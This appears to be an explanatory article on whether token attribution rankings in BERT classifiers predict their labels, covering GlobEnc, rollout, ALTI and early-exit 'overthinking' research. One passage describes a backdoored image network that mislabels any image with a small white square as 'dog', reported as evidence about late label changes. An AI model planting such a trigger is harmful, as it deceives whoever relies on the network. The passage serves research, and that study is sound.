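# Whether the ranking of input tokens in a transformer classifier predicts its final label

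## How a transformer classifier reaches a label, and what a token ranking records

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Since 2018, many such classifiers have been transformers, which are neural networks that represent each word of the input as a vector and update those vectors through a stack of layers. The network contains millions of learned numbers and no written rule, so people who want to know why it gave a label often use attribution methods. These methods score each word by how much the network relied on it, and sorting the words by score gives a ranking. Whether the top-ranked words can be read as the reason for the label depends on what the network does between the words and the label, and on what the scores measure.

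### From a review to a label

Most experiments on this question use BERT. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, describes a base version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters (learned numbers), trained in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from books and Wikipedia to fill in masked words and to tell whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, a user adds a small output layer and trains the whole network further on labelled examples of a single task.

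The running example is a short review, "a deep and meaningful film," from *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022). The paper's BERT model, fine-tuned on the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), correctly labels it positive.

BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 30,000. It then adds a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator at the end. If every word stays whole, the review becomes eight tokens: CLS, "a", "deep", "and", "meaningful", "film", the full stop and the separator.

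Each token then gets a starting vector, or embedding, of 768 numbers. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. The starting vector of CLS is therefore the same for every review, and "meaningful" can affect the label only if the model's layers pass information from it into the CLS vector.

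The vehicle for that is attention, the first of two blocks inside each encoder layer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the design in 2017. From each token's vector the block computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and returns a weighted sum of the values:

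$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. BERT-base runs twelve of these calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned parameters, and combines their outputs. If the weight from CLS to "meaningful" is large, a large share of the value vector of "meaningful" is added to CLS. But if that value vector has a small norm, it changes CLS little even with a large weight, which is one reason attention weights alone make poor attributions.

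The other block is a feed-forward network. It expands each token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 768. It processes each vector separately, so no information passes between tokens, but it can transform the information already in the vector.

Around each of the two blocks sits the same piece of plumbing:

$$\text{output} = \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Block}(x))$$

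The "$x +$" is the residual connection, which adds the block's input back to its output, so a layer modifies a vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalisation then subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Because of the residual connection, a token's vector comes mostly from the same token's vector in earlier layers, and an attribution method that ignores this will overstate how much tokens mix. The division makes the contribution of "deep" to the normalised vector depend on what everything else added. BERT follows the 2017 arrangement and normalises after the addition. Newer transformers usually normalise the input of each block instead, as the textbook chapter *The Transformer Block* explains, which leaves an unscaled path from bottom to top.

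After twelve layers the classification head takes the CLS vector and ignores the others. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write it as two small layers, where "act" is a non-linear function:

$$y = \text{act}(x_{\text{CLS}} W_{\text{pool}} + b_{\text{pool}})\, W_{\text{cls}} + b_{\text{cls}}$$

The result $y$ holds one score per class. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the final label. For example, if the review gets 2.0 for positive and −1.5 for negative (invented figures), the probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.03, and the label is positive. Scores of 0.1 and 0.0 would give the same label. Because the label depends only on which score is highest, a large change in the scores can leave it unchanged, and a tiny change can alter it when the top two scores are close.

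Passing everything through one vector makes influence easier to trace, since there is only one place to look. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls CLS a suboptimal bottleneck, because the other tokens and the intermediate layers hold useful information that the final CLS vector drops.

### From attributions to a ranking

A token attribution is a number that represents how much an input token contributed to a particular target, which must be specified each time. The target may be an internal state, such as the CLS vector after layer 5, or an output, such as the score for the positive label.

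*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) gives an example of attribution to an internal state. Its method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients to measure how sensitive a vector inside the network is to small changes in each input token's vector. Applied to the CLS token, it showed that most of the context came from tokens around the separator between two sentences, which makes sense for a network whose pre-training included judging whether one sentence follows another. This result describes where the vector's contents came from and does not involve a class label.

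Other methods take the vector apart. They write the CLS vector as a sum of pieces, one for each input token:

$$x_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_k x_{\text{CLS} \leftarrow k}$$

The length of each piece can then serve as the token's attribution. A length is never negative and doesn't record the piece's direction, which affects the head's output. Of two pieces with equal length, one may raise the score for the positive label while the other lowers it.

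Whatever the method, sorting the tokens by the size of their attributions gives the token ranking. This literature calls a token at or near the top "decisive", although its rank alone doesn't show that removing it would change the label. Sorting also discards the gaps between attributions, so the ranking is the same whether "meaningful" leads narrowly or accounts for nearly all of the attribution.

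To compare two rankings of the same tokens, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a work on how to assess explanation methods, gives the usual formula:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$. The value ranges from 1 (same order) through 0 (no monotonic relation) to −1 (exact reversal). The formula holds only when no two tokens tie. The general version, which handles ties, is the Pearson correlation computed on the ranks. The benchmark paper *RedactionBench* (2026) also gives this version.

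The example below uses invented attributions for four tokens of the review. Method A might be an attribution computed at an early layer, and method B a reference to check it against.

| Token | Attribution A | Rank A | Attribution B | Rank B | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meaningful | 0.50 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| deep | 0.20 | 3 | 0.22 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| film | 0.25 | 2 | 0.12 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
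| and | 0.05 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 2)/(4 \times 15) = 0.8$. The two methods' rankings differ only in the order of "deep" and "film".

If they had disagreed about whether "meaningful" or "deep" comes first, $\rho$ would still be 0.8, because the coefficient gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom. In a longer text, a single swap of neighbours barely changes $\rho$. With 20 tokens, exchanging the top two leaves it above 0.998. A high correlation therefore means that two orders broadly agree, but not necessarily on the most important token.

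### Reading a label before the last layer

A standard BERT classifier produces one label, after its last layer. Each earlier layer passes only vectors to the next. Every layer has its own CLS vector, and *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) pools several of them to try to improve classification. A readout is any method of finding what label a given layer's CLS vector would yield.

The most direct kind is an internal classifier, which is a small classifier trained on the vectors of one intermediate layer. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) attaches one to each layer so that the network can stop early on easy inputs. The prediction at layer $i$ is $y_i = C_i(h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the state after that layer and $C_i$ is its internal classifier. The label is again the class with the highest score. For the review, the label might be negative at layers 1 to 3 and positive from layer 4 on.

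One can also reuse the network's own output layer without training anything new. In language models that generate text, this is called the logit lens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a transformer refines its representation step by step, so the matrix that turns the last state into word scores can be applied to earlier states too. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses the technique to follow how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. *DecoderLens* (2023) points out that the logit lens is defined only for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. BERT is an encoder, so the technique does not apply to it unchanged. The nearest equivalent would be to feed the CLS vector from an earlier layer to the final classification head, but in ordinary fine-tuning that head has only received vectors from layer 12.

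A late flip occurs when the label at an intermediate layer differs from the final label. It is harmful if a correct label becomes wrong and helpful if a wrong label becomes correct. Because the intermediate label comes from a readout added to the network, a flip may be an artifact of that readout.

### The passage that raises the question

GlobEnc briefly connects token rankings to readouts in section 4.5.4. Modarressi and colleagues computed a token ranking for the CLS vector at every layer of BERT using rollout, which multiplies the attribution matrices of successive layers to trace influence back to the input. They compared each ranking with a gradient-based reference using Spearman's correlation. The correlation rises with depth, then reaches a plateau after a few layers.

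From it they concluded that "BERT identifies decisive tokens only after the first few layers", with the final layers making minor adjustments to the order. The ranking thus takes a few layers to form and then mostly stays the same. They warn, citing Zhou and colleagues, that the order of attribution does not necessarily imply the model's final decision, and that the result may still change for better or worse.

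The passage is short, and it folds together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Does the token ranking settle early? This concerns attributions to an internal state, and one answers it by comparing rankings across layers.
2. Does the label change after that point? This needs a readout at the intermediate layers. Token attributions do not come into it.
3. Can anyone read the label off the ranking? This is a question about what information a ranking contains, and it would arise even in a network with a single layer.

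The warning shifts from the last of these to the one before it, moving from a logical claim, that the token ranking does not imply the decision, to a claim about time, that the result may still change. The citation supports only the second claim, because Zhou and colleagues studied labels and error rates at different depths and did not rank tokens.

The answers can easily differ. Even if no label ever changed after layer 4, it might still be impossible to tell from the ranking which label it was. For example, we can treat the sizes under B in the table as the amounts by which those four tokens shift the gap between the positive and negative scores, ignoring the other tokens. If all four shift it towards positive, they sum to +1.00. If "meaningful" shifts it towards negative and the other three towards positive, the sum is −0.22. The ranking by size is the same in both cases, but the label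 is the opposite. Conversely, the ranking could stay fixed from layer 4 onwards while the feed-forward blocks kept changing the CLS vector until it crossed the boundary between the classes.

Researchers explain the gap between ranking and label in three main ways. Modarressi and colleagues inferred from the plateau in 2022 that the network identifies its decisive tokens within the first few layers and afterwards makes only small changes to their order. The early-exit work of Zhou and colleagues instead suggests that the label isn't settled until late in the network, regardless of what happens to the tokens. DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues published in 2023, rests on the view that the gap closes once each attribution has a sign for or against a class and extends through the entire classification head.

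## The case that BERT finds the decisive tokens in its first few layers

What we can learn about BERT from the plateau depends on how GlobEnc, the attribution method the 2022 paper is named after, ranks tokens. To build the method, Modarressi and colleagues started with the older practice of reading attention weights as attributions and corrected it one component at a time.

### Measuring one layer

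Attention weights mislead because they leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of an attention head with one term per token:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output projection, a matrix that restores the vector to full width. They measured the token's contribution by the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. A token with weight 0.6 and vector length 0.5 then contributes 0.3, while one with weight 0.2 and vector length 4 contributes 0.8, so ranking the two by weight puts them in the wrong order.

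Separator tokens are a real example of this. Earlier studies had found that separators receive very large weights in BERT, but that changing those weights does not affect its predictions of masked words. In 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that large weights on separators tended to coincide with short vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the products were small. They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, although the weights hardly vary with frequency.

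In a full attention block, the terms from all twelve heads add up, and the residual connection adds the receiving token's own earlier vector:

$$z^{+}_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j) + \mathbf{1}[i=j]\, x_i$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when a token contributes to its own position and 0 otherwise. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) compares how much of a position's output comes from other tokens with how much comes from its own token. By raw attention weights, 97% of the output in BERT-base comes from other tokens. The figure is 19% when the analysis includes the residual connection and layer normalisation and uses vector lengths instead of weights.

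Layer normalisation acts on the total, but the 2021 paper divides it among the tokens with an exact identity. If the input is a sum of pieces, $y = \sum_j y_j$, then

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ the learned scale and shift. Each piece loses its own mean, and all pieces share the standard deviation of the total.

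Suppose two tokens contribute the pieces (3, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (4, 0). The total has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so it normalises to (1, −1), leaving $\gamma$ and $\beta$ aside. Subtracting each piece's own mean and dividing by the total's standard deviation turns both pieces into (0.5, −0.5), which add up to the same (1, −1). The first piece was more than twice as long as the second before normalisation, but they are equal afterwards, so an attribution method that skips this step can get the proportions badly wrong.

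Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis stopped at the end of the attention block. Modarressi and colleagues extended it to the end of the layer by adding the residual connection around the feed-forward network and the layer's output normalisation, and took the length of each resulting piece as the attribution. They left out the feed-forward network's own output because its non-linear activation function prevents this kind of split. The network still has an indirect influence, because its output changes the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by. A year later, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposed Value Zeroing, a score that takes the whole encoder block into account.

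### Chaining the layers with rollout

This produces one matrix per layer, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position. Only the layer 1 matrix refers directly to input tokens. From layer 2 on, the vector at the position of "film" also contains information from other tokens, so a large attribution to that position may not be an attribution to the word itself.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The CLS token's attention weights correlated with this measure at 0.69 in layer 1, but at no more than 0.29 in any later layer.

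Their remedy was rollout, which they wrote as a recursion:

$$R^{1} = A^{1}, \qquad R^{\ell} = A^{\ell} R^{\ell-1}$$

Each entry of $R^\ell$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from one input token to one position in layer $\ell$. The strength of a path is the product of the attributions along it.

The following example uses invented numbers for two layers and three tokens, in the order CLS, "meaningful", "film". Each row sums to one, and only the CLS row of the second matrix is needed:

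$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2_{\text{CLS}} = (0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.3)$$

In layer 1, CLS keeps mostly its own content, and the position of "film" takes 0.4 of its content from "meaningful". In layer 2, CLS takes more from the position of "film" (0.3) than from that of "meaningful" (0.2). Multiplying the row by the matrix gives the attributions of the three input tokens to CLS after layer 2:

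| Input token | Through CLS | Through "meaningful" | Through "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.0 | 0.42 |
| meaningful | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.33 |
| film | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.25 |

The word "meaningful" now ranks above "film", although "film" ranks higher when layer 2 is taken alone. More than a third of the attribution for "meaningful" (0.12 of 0.33) reached CLS through the position of "film".

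On the verb task, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema filled their matrices with attention weights averaged over heads and gave the residual connection a fixed share of one half. They acknowledged these simplifications and advised caution in interpreting the results. Of the two, Kobayashi and colleagues' 19% most directly contradicts the fixed share. GlobEnc keeps rollout's recursion but fills the matrices with its own vector lengths.

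### Agreement with gradients

Modarressi and colleagues tested the result on BERT-base, which they fine-tuned separately for three tasks. Besides SST-2, they used MNLI, where the model classifies how one sentence relates logically to another, and HateXplain, a hate-speech detection task. They also ran the main comparison on BERT-large and on ELECTRA, an encoder with a different pre-training task.

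The classification head reads only the final CLS vector, so the analysis used the CLS row of the layer-12 rollout to measure each token's contribution to the decision. But that row doesn't show whether a token counted for or against the predicted label, and it leaves out the head's own computation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes the same limit in image classifiers, where attention rollout estimates contributions to CLS regardless of which class scores highest.

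For the reference ranking they used gradient-times-input saliency:

$$\text{Saliency}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_i} \odot e_i \right\rVert_2$$

Here $e_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$ and $y_c$ is the score of the true class. Multiplying the gradient by the vector takes the vector's size into account. The gradient runs back from the output through the head and all twelve layers, so it reflects the feed-forward networks that GlobEnc omits. The two rankings are thus calculated quite differently, which makes their agreement informative.

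The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the validation examples, for GlobEnc and cruder versions of it. Each method uses rollout to aggregate across the twelve layers.

| What the layer matrices contain | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, fixed residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
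| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, fixed residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus attention-block normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row shows Abnar and Zuidema's original method, which is close to useless on these models. Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing weights with lengths and the fixed residual with the actual one.

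One row looks wrong. Adding the attention-block normalisation makes the description of the layer more complete, and yet the correlation on SST-2 falls from 0.73 to −0.21. To check whether rollout was at fault, Modarressi and colleagues compared single-layer matrices with a gradient-based map of each layer on 256 SST-2 examples, and the same variant did clearly worst there too. (The gradient maps took about two hours to compute, against five seconds for all the other methods together, which is a practical argument for decomposition.)

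They traced the problem to a few dimensions in which the learned scale $\gamma$ is extreme. They speculated that the output normalisation partly cancels the effect of the attention-block normalisation, because the extreme values in the two run in opposite directions. If so, a method that stops between the two normalisations measures the vectors before their distortion has been partly undone.

On BERT-large, GlobEnc's correlations were 0.83, 0.77 and 0.76 for the three tasks, and on ELECTRA they were 0.64, 0.68 and 0.47. It beat every cruder version on both models. These final-layer figures support the method in general but don't show at which layer the curve would flatten in those two models.

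### Where the curve flattens

The final-layer results make it reasonable to use GlobEnc as a measure at every layer. The reference is always the saliency for the full network's output. For BERT-base on SST-2, the correlations were as follows.

| Attribution to CLS | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc's matrix for that layer alone | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
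| GlobEnc with rollout up to that layer | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The two rows agree at layer 1 because there are no earlier layers to multiply by. By layer 6 the rollout correlation has risen by 1.21, and the remaining six layers add 0.03. Modarressi and colleagues' curves flatten this way for all but one of the variants they compared. The curve for attention weights with a measured residual rises steadily instead, which they attribute to the correction borrowed from GlobEnc.

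They infer from this, roughly, that the later layers seem to leave the order of tokens mostly alone and to work with tokens that CLS has already taken in. The saliency ranking reflects what the output of the whole network is sensitive to, and after a few layers the ranking of tokens by their contribution to CLS already matches it about as well as it ever will. If a later layer moved a lot of new information from, say, "film" into CLS, "film" would climb the contribution ranking at that layer. The correlation between the two rankings would then normally rise or fall, but it barely changes.

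This reading is sensible, and nothing in the network forces the ranking to settle by the halfway layer. But it assumes that the flattening comes from BERT and not from the matrix multiplication. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also stresses that rollout approximates propagation and does not describe the exact hidden states.

Modarressi and colleagues mapped the attributions to CLS layer by layer for two sentences that the model labels correctly, the running example and "big fat waste of time." In the first few layers, CLS draws mostly on itself and the other tokens have marginal weight. In deeper layers, the attribution moves to "meaningful" in the running example and to "waste" in the other sentence.

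That fits the architecture, since CLS needs some layers to collect anything specific to a review. The positions of the other words also take in information from the sentiment words, so by the last layer information from "meaningful" has spread through the whole sentence. But the two examples are easy, with a single obvious sentiment word each. A human reader's agreement with the ranking also doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

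### Other evidence about depth

Some support comes from measurements that don't use rollout. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) found that, on average, positions take a larger share of their content from other tokens in early layers than in late ones. The rank correlation between this share and depth is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base, a model of the same type. If tokens exchange the most content in early layers, the make-up of the CLS vector probably changes most there too. But the figures are averages over all positions in models without fine-tuning, so they make it more plausible that the CLS ranking settles early but don't show that it does.

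Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment also shows a plateau. Besides rollout, they tried attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between CLS and each input token. Its correlation with the token-replacement reference rose from 0.32 in layer 1 to 0.44 in layer 2 and 0.70 in layer 3, then stayed there for the remaining three layers. Attention flow uses neither gradients nor a product of matrices, so this result is useful corroboration. But rollout's correlation on the same model kept rising until layer 5 of 6, so the depth at which a ranking appears to settle depends partly on how one combines the layers.

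They also applied rollout to DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2. The correlation with gradients was 0.11 at layer 1 and 0.13 at layer 6. This curve is also flat, but it doesn't show when the model finds its decisive tokens, because the rollout ranking never resembles the gradient ranking. The plateau in GlobEnc is evidence of when this happens because the correlation rises steeply before levelling off at 0.77.

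The closest relative of GlobEnc is ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, developed in the same year. They start from the same division of the attention block into per-token pieces and also chain the layers by rollout, but they doubt that the length of a piece is the right measure of its contribution. If a layer's output is $y_i$ and the piece from token $j$ is $T_i(x_j)$, they measure how close the piece comes to the output:

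$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} \propto \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})$$

The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. Take three tokens with the pieces (3, 0), (1, 4) and (0, −4), which add up to (4, 0). (3, 0) ranks last by length, at 3 compared with about 4.1 and 4. But the other two largely cancel each other, so the output is mostly (3, 0). Its distance from the output is 1, so its contribution is 4 − 1 = 3. The distances of the other pieces are 7 and 8, which exceed 4, so their contributions are zero.

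How often such cancellation matters depends on the layer. When all vectors point in nearly the same direction, a vector's length is a good guide to its contribution. Ferrando and colleagues found that the vectors point in widely different directions, especially in the first layers, where the directions are almost evenly spread. Length is therefore least reliable in the layers where GlobEnc's curve climbs. Some of the poor agreement in the earliest layers could come from using length as the measure. If so, BERT might find its decisive tokens even sooner than the curve suggests.

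On 500 SST-2 sentences, ALTI's attributions correlated with the length of the gradient at 0.56 for BERT and 0.69 for RoBERTa. Plain attention rollout scored about zero on both and did better only on DistilBERT, which has fewer layers. Ferrando and colleagues explain that rollout's matrices converge in deeper models until all rows look alike, with extremely high attributions for CLS and the separator.

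They also tested rollout with the 2021 vector lengths, which include the attention-block normalisation, and obtained a correlation of 0.41 for BERT. Modarressi and colleagues had reported −0.21 for the same combination. The two groups used different gradient references and different samples of SST-2, and the size of the gap is a reason not to read too much into the absolute level of any one correlation.

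ALTI's scores, too, are for the last layer only. A comparison across models is more suggestive. When BERT and DistilBERT predicted the same class, ALTI ranked the tokens of a sentence more similarly in the two models than three gradient-based methods did. A ranking that a shallower network can reproduce evidently doesn't need twelve layers to form, though DistilBERT may do the same work in fewer steps.

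## The case that later layers can still change the label

Even if BERT has identified its decisive tokens by layer 6, the label may still change in the remaining six layers. Most of the evidence comes from research on early exit, which attaches readouts to intermediate layers so that a network that already has the right label halfway through can stop there and save half the computation.

### Labels that image networks lose

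Zhou and colleagues use "overthinking" in the sense that Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) introduced in *Shallow-Deep Networks*. Kaya and colleagues studied convolutional image classifiers, which have neither tokens nor a CLS vector, so their results apply to BERT only by analogy.

They attached six internal classifiers to each of four networks, after roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's computation. Each classifier shrinks the layer's output and passes it through one fully connected layer. For their main case study, they froze a trained network and trained only the added classifiers, so the network's final labels did not change.

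*Shallow-Deep Networks* says that a network overthinks an image whenever any internal classifier gives the correct label. Overthinking is always wasteful, because the remaining layers use computation unnecessarily. It is also destructive if the final label is wrong, because later layers have then changed a correct label to an incorrect one.

The case study is VGG-16, a standard image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. VGG-16 labels 59% of the test images correctly. The totals below come from the figures that Kaya and colleagues give for each classifier.

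| Correct at some internal classifier | Correct at the end | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 55% |
| Yes | No | 16% |
| No | Yes | 4% |
| No | No | 25% |

VGG-16 gets 41% of images wrong, including 16% of all images that it had labeled correctly at an earlier stage. If the network could stop at the first correct label, its accuracy would be 75% instead of 59%. Across all the networks and tasks, an earlier stage had the correct label for up to half of the errors.

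This way of counting is generous, since only one of the six classifiers has to be correct. With 200 classes, a lucky guess is rare. But on a two-class task such as SST-2, six independent coin tosses would include the correct label for 98% of inputs, so the method wouldn't give a meaningful number for sentiment classifiers.

The internal classifiers also gave the lost labels low probabilities, averaging about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct labels. A rule that stops as soon as a classifier is confident will therefore miss most of them. Such a rule raised the frozen network's accuracy only from 58.6% to 60.4%.

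The largest late changes of label in the paper occur in a network with a backdoor. Someone who controls a network's training can plant a backdoor, which leaves the network behaving normally until a trigger appears in the input. Kaya and colleagues used a VGG-16 that labels an image "dog" whenever it has a small white square in the bottom right corner. On images with the square, accuracy was 87% at the fourth internal classifier, 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final output. Stopping once a classifier reached a confidence of 0.8 raised accuracy to 84%.

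The label changes here because an attacker trained the network to mislabel images that contain a white square. The square is in the image from the start, but the wrong label only takes over in the last part of the network. The experiment shows that late layers can override a label that earlier layers support, but it doesn't measure how often this happens after ordinary training.

Kaya and colleagues also looked at attributions, which is rare in this literature. They found 46 images that only the first internal classifier labels correctly, and ran some of these through Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. The first classifier relied on the general shape of the object and the final classifier on fine details. For example, the first classifier labeled one image "banana", but the final classifier labeled it "ice cream" because of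 the banana's exposed top.

On these images, the attribution changed along with the label. If that were typical, a stable token ranking would be some evidence that the label is stable too, which is more optimistic than GlobEnc's warning. But this is weak support, because the images are few and selected, and each map explains a different class. Maps for "banana" and "ice cream" could differ even if both came from the same layer.

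### Patience as a stopping rule

Zhou and colleagues, whom Modarressi and colleagues cite for their warning, applied the idea of overthinking to BERT-type models. In their motivating experiment, they used ALBERT-base, a relative of BERT whose twelve layers share parameters, on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. They measured the error rate and the entropy of the predicted probabilities at increasing depth. Entropy is low when the model is confident, meaning it puts nearly all the probability on one class. Entropy kept falling with depth, but the error rate began to rise after layer 10.

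A rule that trusts confidence would be no help there, so they proposed one that relies on agreement between layers. It has one setting, the patience $t$, and works like this:

1. Run layer 1, read its label from its internal classifier, and set a counter to 0.
2. Run the next layer and read its label.
3. If the label matches the previous layer's, add 1 to the counter. Otherwise reset it to 0.
4. If the counter equals $t$, stop and return the current label. If this was the last layer, return its label anyway. Otherwise go back to step 2.

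Suppose a positive review produces the following (invented) labels in a 12-layer model.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − |
| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

With $t = 6$, the setting in their main experiments, the model stops after layer 10 and returns the correct label, avoiding the harmful flip at layer 12. With $t = 2$, it stops after layer 3, before the helpful flip at layer 4, and returns the wrong label. With $t = 8$, the counter never reaches 8, and the model returns the wrong label from layer 12. On real data, the accuracy of the 12-layer ALBERT peaked at a patience of 6 or 7 and fell at lower and higher values. Zhou and colleagues explain both declines in much the same way.

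They also offer a proof that patience can improve accuracy. In a 12-layer model whose internal classifiers each err on 20% of inputs and whose final classifier errs on 10%, the rule beats the final classifier for any patience of at least 4. A wrong exit at $t = 4$ needs five wrong labels in a row, and $0.2^5$ is only 0.03%. But this calculation assumes that the classifiers err independently. Neighbouring layers pass on most of the same vector through the residual connection, so their classifiers will tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes the argument much weaker.

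The experiments came out differently for the two models. These are accuracies on the development sets, with $t = 6$:

| Model | MNLI, all layers | MNLI, patience | SST-2, all layers | SST-2, patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 84.6 | 85.1 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

Stopping early improved ALBERT's results but worsened BERT's. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's intermediate layers were never connected to an output layer during pre-training. ALBERT may be less affected because it uses the same weights to produce its intermediate and final states, although they did not test this.

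The difference between models complicates GlobEnc's warning. Modarressi and colleagues observed their plateau in BERT, but the rising error curve comes from ALBERT. In BERT, the layers that the patience rule skipped did slightly more good than harm.

The ALBERT gain may also have causes other than avoided harmful flips. Zhou and colleagues point out that requiring seven classifiers in a row to agree works a little like a vote. They also trained all the classifiers together with the network, weighting each classifier's loss by its depth. The final classifier of a 12-layer model then has only 12/78, or 15%, of the total weight, so the resulting network differs from the ordinarily fine-tuned ones that GlobEnc analysed.

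Zhou and colleagues measured no attributions and reported no per-input counts of label flips, so their results can't show that a label changed while the token ranking stayed the same, or how many labels changed.

### Why accuracy curves understate flips

The missing counts matter because accuracy records only the balance of two opposite movements:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{final}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{early}} = \text{helpful flips} - \text{harmful flips}$$

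Take 1,000 reviews and compare the labels at layer 10 with the final labels (the numbers are invented):

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at layer 10 | 850 | 50 |
| Wrong at layer 10 | 40 | 60 |

The last two layers changed 9% of the labels, but accuracy fell only from 90% at layer 10 to 89% at the end, because 5% of labels went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. A plot of accuracy would therefore make the network look almost finished by layer 10. In a two-class task, these accuracies could occur with anywhere from 1% to 21% of labels changing. With more classes the range is wider, because a label can change from one wrong class to another without affecting accuracy.

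Changing a real classifier can correct many labels while making many others wrong. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares two ways of getting a label from Laya, an encoder that chooses among named options. On 1,000 examples from the CLINC150 dataset, switching methods corrected 337 labels and made 124 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 213. Accuracy nearly doubled, even though more than half of the 231 originally correct labels became wrong. This comparison concerns how the label is obtained rather than depth, but gains and losses between layers can be counted the same way.

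One can report harmful flips for a single layer without the generosity of counting any correct classifier. *Vertical Fusion* (2026), a study of image transformers, defines for each layer $\ell$

$$c_\ell = P(\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = y \mid \hat{y}^{(L)} \neq y)$$

This is the share of the final layer's errors that layer $\ell$ gets right. In the table above, it is 50 out of 110, or 45%, which is higher than a one-point drop in accuracy would suggest.

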